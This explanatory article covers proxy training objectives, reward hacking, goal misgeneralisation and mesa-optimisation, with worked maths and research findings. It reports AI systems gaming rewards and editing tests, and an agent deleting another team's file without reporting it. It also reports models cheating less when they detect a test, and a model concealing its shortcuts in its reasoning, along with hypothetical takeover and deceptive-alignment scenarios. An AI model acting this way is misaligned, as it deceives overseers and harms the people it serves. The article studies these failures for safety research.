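# Proxy training objectives and the goals that AI systems learn from them

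## From developers' intentions to a trained system

A proxy training objective is a measurable quantity that developers use to train an AI system in place of what they want from it. For example, the developers of a chatbot may want helpful answers and train it on ratings from people who read its answers. Helpful answers usually get high ratings, but a confident wrong answer can also get a high rating if it pleases the reader. Training may therefore make the chatbot better at earning high ratings but less helpful. The chatbot may also learn a goal other than earning high ratings, because any finite amount of training is consistent with many goals. Both problems are part of AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

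### How developers train a system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Nobody sets the parameters by hand. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers write down an objective function that they hope captures the task, and a learning algorithm searches for parameters that score well on it. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how the score would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a little in the direction that improves it. The score, or training signal, may be a prediction error (a "loss"), a human rating or a reward.

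A trained network's policy is the rule it stores that maps what the system observes to what it does. In a video game, the observation is the picture on the screen and the action is a button press. Language models can be described in the same way. *DéjàQ* (2026) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action, and the old text with that token added as the new situation.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function returns a number, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The reward function takes a state of the environment, an action and the state that follows, and returns a real number, $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$. The algorithm aims to maximize the expected total reward over time, often giving later rewards somewhat less weight. Hubinger and colleagues point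 out that once training stops, the network's outputs depend on its learned parameters and no longer on the reward function. Any goal the system has must therefore be encoded in those parameters.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but that doesn't make it a useful assistant, so developers fine-tune it by training it further with a signal closer to what they want. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, take pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback as their model of how developers build advanced systems. In the common form of that method, people compare pairs of outputs and pick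 the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This signal is two steps removed from what the developers want, because the reward model approximates the raters' judgement, which is itself a proxy for the developers' wishes.

A newer kind of fine-tuning drops the reward model and uses tasks that a program can check. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining. In mathematics the program compares the model's answer with a known one; in coding it runs a suite of tests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds compilers, equation solvers and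 theorem provers to the list of checkers. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the model's answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ is the pass-or-fail reward. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference version of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, has the model answer the same task several times and reinforces the answers that beat the group's average.

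The survey credits such checkers with eliminating the "proxy gap" of learned rewards. They do avoid the errors of a reward model, but passing a test suite is still a proxy for working code, and a pass-or-fail mark reflects only the aspects of the answer that the program checks.

Training of any kind also covers only some of the situations a system will meet. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those that come later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She nearly always met her friends in restaurants, so booking a restaurant was nearly always the same as arranging what she preferred. Then the pandemic arrived, and she preferred video calls. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of the training data. There are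 always many such features, including the absence of a major world war and cheap clean water in rich countries. Developers can vary some of them in training, but only if they think of them first.

### Three objectives and two gaps

To describe what can go wrong between the developers' wishes and the finished system, Shah and colleagues borrow a scheme from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. It separates three objectives:

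- The *ideal objective*, or "wishes", is the good behaviour that the designers have in mind, whether or not they have managed to write it down. It is the intended goal.
- The *design objective*, or "blueprint", is what they actually use to build the system. In a trained system this is the training signal.
- The *revealed objective*, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what the system ends up doing. It corresponds to the learned goal.

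Outer misalignment occurs when the design objective differs from the ideal one. It may lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on the flawed signal by behaving in ways the developers didn't want. Inner misalignment occurs when the revealed objective differs from the design objective. It typically takes the form of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that received correct feedback during training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

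The words "inner" and "outer" come from Hubinger and colleagues, who placed the inner problem within the machine learning system and the outer problem between the system and the people outside it. Their inner problem was narrower because it concerned only networks that themselves search for outputs that do well under an objective stored inside them. Shah and colleagues dropped that condition and looked only at behaviour. This made their notion of a goal less tidy, because the objective revealed by a system's behaviour depends on the environment, so one system can have several.

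Scoring the bad behaviour with the original training signal can distinguish the two gaps, at least in principle. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a system exploiting a misspecified reward scores well on that reward, while a system that has learned a different goal scores poorly on it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the specification as flawed in the first case and underspecified in the second.

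The test can fail in practice. InstructGPT was a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues guessed that few such questions had come up in fine-tuning, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the training as well as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". That would make the advice a case of goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above the other two aims during training, and they might well have preferred the shoplifting tips to a refusal. In that case, the training signal was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed on such questions. Shah and colleagues left the case open, which seems right, because if the raters were split, their feedback gives no clear standard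 for judging the answer.

Both gaps can occur in the same system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how developers can state a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalise badly from that statement. Distinguishing them is still useful in practice because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes, technical remedies for a bad specification tend to look very different from remedies for bad generalisation. Better raters or stricter tests improve the training signal, but a system can still learn the wrong goal from a perfect signal.

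### A maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of this. Developers train an agent to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. They want it to reach doors, so the reward is exactly right and the outer gap is zero. But every door in the training mazes happens to be red. If nothing else in those mazes is red, a reward function that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would return the same values throughout training. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would take the same paths and collect the same rewards, so the rewards provide no basis for selecting one over the other.

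The agent then enters a maze where the door is blue and some other objects are red. It may go to the blue door, as intended. It may instead navigate just as skilfully to a red object, which earns nothing under the reward that trained it. Or the unfamiliar colours may confuse it, and it may bump into walls. That would be a capability failure, since the agent would no longer be competently pursuing anything.

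Adding a modest number of mazes with blue doors would help, because an agent that heads for red things would start to lose reward. Adding a million more mazes with red doors would not help, since each one rewards both goals equally. Even with the blue doors, other goals would still fit the training rewards, such as "reach a door that is red or blue", which differs from the intended goal when a door is green.

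*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls the full set of candidate goals the training-compatible goal set, $G_T$. A goal, expressed as a reward function, belongs to $G_T$ if the action that the trained agent would take in each state it visited during training has the highest expected reward under that function. In the maze example, "reach a door" and "reach something red" both belong to $G_T$.

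The definition refers only to behaviour. It doesn't establish that a network contains a goal, which Krakovna and Kramar assume, or single out one member of the set. According to Shah and colleagues, the solution a network reaches depends on chance effects, such as the random starting values of its parameters, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

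### Where the terms came from

The worry is older than the term "goal misgeneralisation". LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* page finds a similar idea in a 2003 mailing-list thread, but Langosco and colleagues trace the public discussion to 2016 and two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, Yudkowsky used the example of natural selection, which shaped DNA for replication and in one case produced brains with goals of their own. Those goals tracked reproduction at first but later stopped doing so reliably. Yudkowsky called such a product a "daemon" of the process that made it. Christiano argued more abstractly that a very general method of prediction could be influenced by goal-directed agents inside its hypotheses. In 2018 Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, defined the "reward-result gap" as the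 difference between the reward model used in training and the reward function that a perfect observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. This definition also covered incompetence, since an agent that explored too little or saw too few rewards would show a gap. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) set out to replace "daemon", which they found misleading and too suggestive of human traits, and introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment". They also distinguished the case where a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. Langosco and colleagues first called that case "objective robustness failure", then switched to "goal misgeneralisation", a term that Rohin Shah had proposed.

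### From a wrong goal to a dangerous one

An agent that walks to the wrong object in a maze does no harm, but a far more capable system with the wrong goal could. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. A company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, and human programmers compare the results. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. For a long time the best way to do that is to write good code, so nobody notices anything wrong. As the system becomes more capable, it finds a better way, which is to run illicit copies of itself, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

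The general argument behind stories like this has three steps, and Ngo and colleagues develop a version of it for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. First, the training signal is an imperfect measure of what developers want, so training will sometimes reward behaviour that they would reject. Second, the goal that a system learns can differ from the signal, even when the signal is correct. Third, many of the goals that a system might learn would give it reason to acquire resources and stay in operation, because both help achieve almost anything else. The third step assumes that the goals are broad in scope. An agent whose only goal is to reach red things in a small maze has no use for money, so Ngo and colleagues focus on goals that extend over long periods, large scales and unfamiliar situations.

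## Training signals that only approximate what is wanted

When a training signal misses something developers care about, training rewards behaviour they would reject. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists several examples of reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing the intended task. In a boat-racing game, an AI-controlled boat spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. A robot whose task was to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model scored this as success.

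The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The pattern also appears in human behavior. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

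### Why signals fall short

Some of what people want is hard to measure, so developers leave it out of the training signal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that ranks posts or videos. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and the community's well-being is extremely hard. A ranking system trained on clicks and watch time gets no reward for protecting that well-being.

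Human ratings cover more than a list of criteria, because a person can notice things that nobody thought to list. But raters can judge only what they can see. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), training can reinforce an authoritative tone or neat formatting if these reliably won approval. Replacing the raters with an AI judge makes ratings cheaper, but the signal then reflects the judge's blind spots and its preferences in language.

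Automatic checkers ignore tone, but they check only part of the task. A mathematics grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess followed by invented reasoning. A coding agent with access to the test files may be able to pass by rewriting them.

Wang and colleagues describe all these signals as compression. What people want has many dimensions, and the signal reduces them to one number, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. If the bad behaviour is easier to produce than the good one, training will tend to find it. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It helps show what ratings and test suites have in common, but it doesn't explain when the lost information matters, since every grade loses information and many are still useful.

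### When omitted qualities pay for measured ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model to find out when an incomplete proxy does harm. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise at once. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The person gives an AI system a proxy that counts only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the system maximizes that proxy.

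Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

Suppose ten units of some resource are split over three attributes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true value $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{c}$. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The best split is the equal one, worth 5.48. Suppose also that the proxy counts only $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. Starting from the equal split, the system moves everything out of $c$ and ends at (5, 5, 0). The proxy score rises from 3.65 to 4.47, while the true value falls from 5.48 to 4.47.

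The starting point makes a difference. If $c$ begins with most of the resources, the same proxy does good before it does harm:

| Units for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Proxy score, $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ | True value, $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{c}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Early in this run, the proxy appears to work. The true value then drops below where it began, while the proxy score rises throughout.

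The loss here is limited because $\sqrt{c}$ can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Replacing the square roots with logarithms would meet these conditions. The equal split would then be worth 3.61. With only 0.02 units left for $c$ and the rest divided equally, the true value would be −0.70, and it would fall without limit as $c$ approached zero. Logarithms are closer than square roots to how people value things like food or air.

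At the other extreme, suppose the true value were $a+b+c$. The system would still reduce $c$ to zero, but the total would stay at ten and nobody would be worse off. Omitting $c$ from the objective therefore does no harm by itself in this model. The harm comes from diminishing returns, or from each additional unit taking more resources to produce. In either case, the last units of one thing are worth more than the extra amount of another gained by giving them up.

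The model also assumes that all attributes compete with one another for resources, but often they don't. A clearer explanation may both please a rater and help the reader, in which case optimising for the rating also improves what the signal doesn't measure. The result is best read as a warning about optimisation that continues after these shared improvements have run out.

Two of the model's other assumptions suggest remedies. One is that the system may change anything. If it must hold $c$ fixed, it moves from (3, 1, 6) to (2, 2, 6), and the true value rises from 5.18 to 5.28. But developers would need to tell the system what to leave alone, and they omitted those things from the proxy because they couldn't list or measure them.

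The other assumption is that the proxy never changes. Counting $a$ and $b$ is a good choice at (1, 1, 8), where an extra unit of either is worth more than an extra unit of $c$, but it becomes a bad choice at the equal split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining by updating the proxy to count whatever currently matters most per unit of resource. This requires that the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than the person can react, and never obstructs the updates. If the system might waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

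### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked a more general question, which was whether any imperfect proxy is safe under all circumstances. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress on one measure and is a step backwards on the other. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

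"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same set of rooms. To raise this proxy score, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two counted rooms, and it can lose at most one point for the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

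That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. Its average proxy score is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning the attic every day and stops cleaning the kitchen, the proxy score rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

The main theorem extends this to every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so ranks all policies equally, or if both rank every policy in the same order. In the second case, the proxy isn't really an approximation.

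The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less. These frequencies can vary smoothly because the policy can choose actions at random. Each reward function defines a slope over the space of frequencies. Unless both slopes point in exactly the same direction, some small change in the frequencies increases the expected reward under one function and decreases it under the other.

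Restricting the set of policies changes the result in some cases. For any finite set of policies that differ in their frequencies, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of its ranking. The set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is finite in these environments. But the theorem only establishes that an unhackable proxy exists, and developers may well have a different one. The original result still applies if the set is restricted to policies that are close to the best possible, or to those that are nearly deterministic, because both restrictions still allow small adjustments in every direction.

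*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under the proxy. This shows how small the set may need to be for a guarantee. The result is useful because it compares the end of training with a known baseline, but it doesn't cover any policy in between.

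Many researchers find the definition too demanding. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive", since almost any proxy fails it. Skalse and colleagues partly agree. The definition treats a tiny disagreement between the rewards, or one that would never arise in training, the same as a disastrous one. It also applies the same way whichever reward is the proxy. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy.

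A proxy can therefore be hackable without being hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others, who wrote deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a simplified reward is safe however hard a system optimises it. How much optimisation is too much for a given proxy is an empirical question.

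### How over-optimisation sets in

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements for language models in 2022. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

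They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, and fitted these curves to the gold score:

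$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and its prediction held when they then ran the experiment with $n$ up to 60,000.

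Larger reward models and more data both improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but, somewhat surprisingly, didn't over-optimise more. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving far enough to over-optimise, but didn't improve the gold score available at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

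They also asked which version of Goodhart's law could produce such curves. In the simplest version, the proxy equals the true score plus random noise, so picking the highest proxy scores partly picks lucky noise. If noise and true quality vary equally, only half of an apparent gain is real. But under ordinary assumptions about the noise, the true score never falls as the proxy rises, so the measured decline needs a further cause. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that heavy optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's own training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

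Later work found the same problem in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 instead of a gold model to judge the outputs, and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well too. Longer answers are a well-known way to win approval without being more helpful, but correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

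The 2022 experiments left the role of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that holds however cleverly anyone uses the data:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is how far the policy may move (the square of Gao and colleagues' $d$), $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible responses, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $M$ comes from two facts. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

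Adding data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 38 per cent if $p$ is close to 1. Moving the policy further than the data supports does not raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. The derivation assumes that the quality of each response is independent of all others, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

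### Reward hacking in current models

Current systems vary widely in how often they game tasks. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published tests that put models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Such tests can detect a model gaming a new task, but they don't show whether training rewarded the same habit.

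Low cheating rates are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice spent a few days on the work, tested one environment, and calls the result very tentative.

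A penalty for taking shortcuts is also a training signal, and can be just as imperfect as the signals that led to the shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

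*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and didn't feed into any production model. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common during the run, so a decline in shortcuts does not explain why the model mentioned them less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model improved.

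The accident fits the pattern of the ten units. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty in effect counted how often the model mentioned them in its reasoning. A model can reduce those mentions by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning the ones it takes, and leaving them out doesn't lower its reward. The damage went beyond the run's results, because developers read this reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating. Google cites the episode as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes there.

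### Telling reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation

Scoring the behaviour with the original training signal usually distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation, although Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. The spinning boat, an example of reward hacking, collects plenty of points, while the maze agent that walks past a blue door to a red object, an example of goal misgeneralisation, earns none.

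To tell whether a low-scoring behaviour is goal misgeneralisation, developers also have to check whether the training signal was correct when the system learned the behaviour. Suppose a coding agent learns during training to edit the tests that grade it, and its developers later lock the test files. The agent keeps trying to edit them, fails, and scores badly. Judged by the score alone, this would be goal misgeneralisation, but the agent learned the habit because the signal wrongly rewarded it during training.

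## What it means for a system to have learned a goal of its own

An agent that walks past a blue door to get to a red object seems to have the goal of reaching red things. Saying that it has this goal could be a claim about its internal workings, for example that the network compares possible paths and picks one that ends at something red. It could also be only a summary of its behaviour, just as "water seeks the lowest point" summarises what a stream does. Researchers have defined learned goals in both ways, and the definitions don't always agree about real systems.

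### Searching for an internal objective

Hubinger and colleagues defined goals by a system's internal structure, not by what it achieves. In their terms, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective function represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimisers either, since gradient descent has adjusted them to make few errors but they do no optimising themselves.

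Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that do well on the training signal. Sometimes it may produce a network that is also an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the "base optimizer" in that case and the network a "mesa-optimizer". The base objective is the training signal. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses to compare options, and nobody writes it down. A mesa-optimiser is the whole network, described by the kind of algorithm it runs, rather than a small agent inside it.

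Two lines summarise how the objectives are related:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where}$$
$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The top line describes training, which selects the parameters $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. The bottom line describes the network, which uses those parameters to find the policy that best achieves its mesa-objective. $O_{\text{mesa}}$ appears only in the bottom line, so it affects training only through the resulting policy. Two networks with different mesa-objectives therefore get the same score if they behave identically in training. In the formula, the network finds the best possible policy for its objective, which is an idealisation.

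### When training would favour search

Many tasks don't require search. A short list of rules is enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so training need not produce a network that plans its moves. Hubinger and colleagues used a simple model to show why more varied tasks might be different.

Suppose a network will meet $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies that remain. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses to each situation, or on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching whenever it acts. Building such a network costs $f(x)$ bits. The tuning has to cover all $N$ situations, but the network can apply its own search in full to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore

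$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is $x = 5$, and search supplies only 5 of the 1,002.5 bits that each kind gets. With 100 kinds, the best choice is $x = 50$, and search supplies 50 of the 125 bits. With 200 kinds, the best choice is to use all of $P$ to build the search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It leaves out, for instance, whether gradient descent could find the search procedure, since small steps may bring no improvement until most of the procedure is in place. The network's design also matters. A network that can store intermediate results between steps has more time for a long computation, which makes search easier to learn.

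A system may learn to search without a varied training environment. A list of every turn in one long, complicated maze takes more space than a general procedure for solving mazes, so training that favours compact solutions strongly enough could produce a maze-solving search from that maze alone.

### How a wrong objective can pass training

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser robustly aligned if its objective matches the training signal across different situations, and pseudo-aligned if it matches only on past training data. They describe several ways pseudo-alignment can arise and illustrate most of them with imaginary cleaning robots that developers reward for clean floors.

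In side-effect alignment, pursuing the mesa-objective causes the result that training rewards. For example, a robot might be trained to clean floors but have the objective of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible. It does well in training because sweeping leaves the floors clean. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will, because then it can sweep again.

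Instrumental alignment reverses the direction of cause and effect. Another robot's objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot cleans floors to serve its own goal. Once it comes across a potted plant, vacuuming up the soil is a better way to fill the vacuum cleaner.

Side-effect alignment and instrumental alignment are both special cases of proxy alignment, in which increasing some factor $X$ increases both the mesa-objective and the training signal. In side-effect alignment $X$ is the mesa-objective, and in instrumental alignment it is the training signal, but $X$ can also be a third thing. Suppose a cleaning robot's objective were to hear its own vacuum motor. $X$ could then be vacuuming the floor, which produces both the noise and a clean floor. If the robot found that it could leave the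 motor running in a corner, it would get the noise without cleaning the floor.

Approximate alignment occurs when the network can't represent the training signal exactly and stores a rough version of it. A small network might treat every small loose object as dirt, which is usually right but wrong for a dropped earring. Larger networks can store a more accurate version, but Hubinger and colleagues expect them to be more likely to become mesa-optimisers.

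In suboptimality alignment, a system behaves well because of a mistake or a limitation. For example, a robot might aim to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believe that cleaning destroys dirt. It would clean diligently until it learned that the dirt still exists. More realistically, a system might have an objective that it can achieve by a simple, harmless strategy or by a complicated, harmful one. It would behave well until it had run long enough to work out the complicated strategy.

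Suboptimality alignment is a problem for safety testing because a system's behaviour can change when it gains better knowledge or more time to think, even if its surroundings stay the same. The set of training-compatible goals, $G_T$, also doesn't cover every such case. It contains only goals for which the system's behaviour in training was optimal, and a system that hasn't yet found the better, complicated strategy isn't acting optimally for its own goal. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later, is another kind of pseudo-alignment.

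### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The structural definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that it would be difficult to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser, because researchers had no precise general definition of an optimiser and could see little of what happens inside neural networks. They also described a "behavioral objective", which a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. But everything has an objective in this sense. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly maximises a function that returns 1 when it behaves like a bottle cap and 0 otherwise. A useful behavioural definition has to exclude such trivial objectives.

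Langosco and colleagues did this by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. One explanation is that the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that it is a device, $d$, which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. Each explanation has its own probability for the path:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

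The weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are prior probabilities, or how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone has seen the path. A common choice for $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ makes a path exponentially more likely as its total reward under $R$ rises, so an agent can make mistakes and still count as an agent. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths there.

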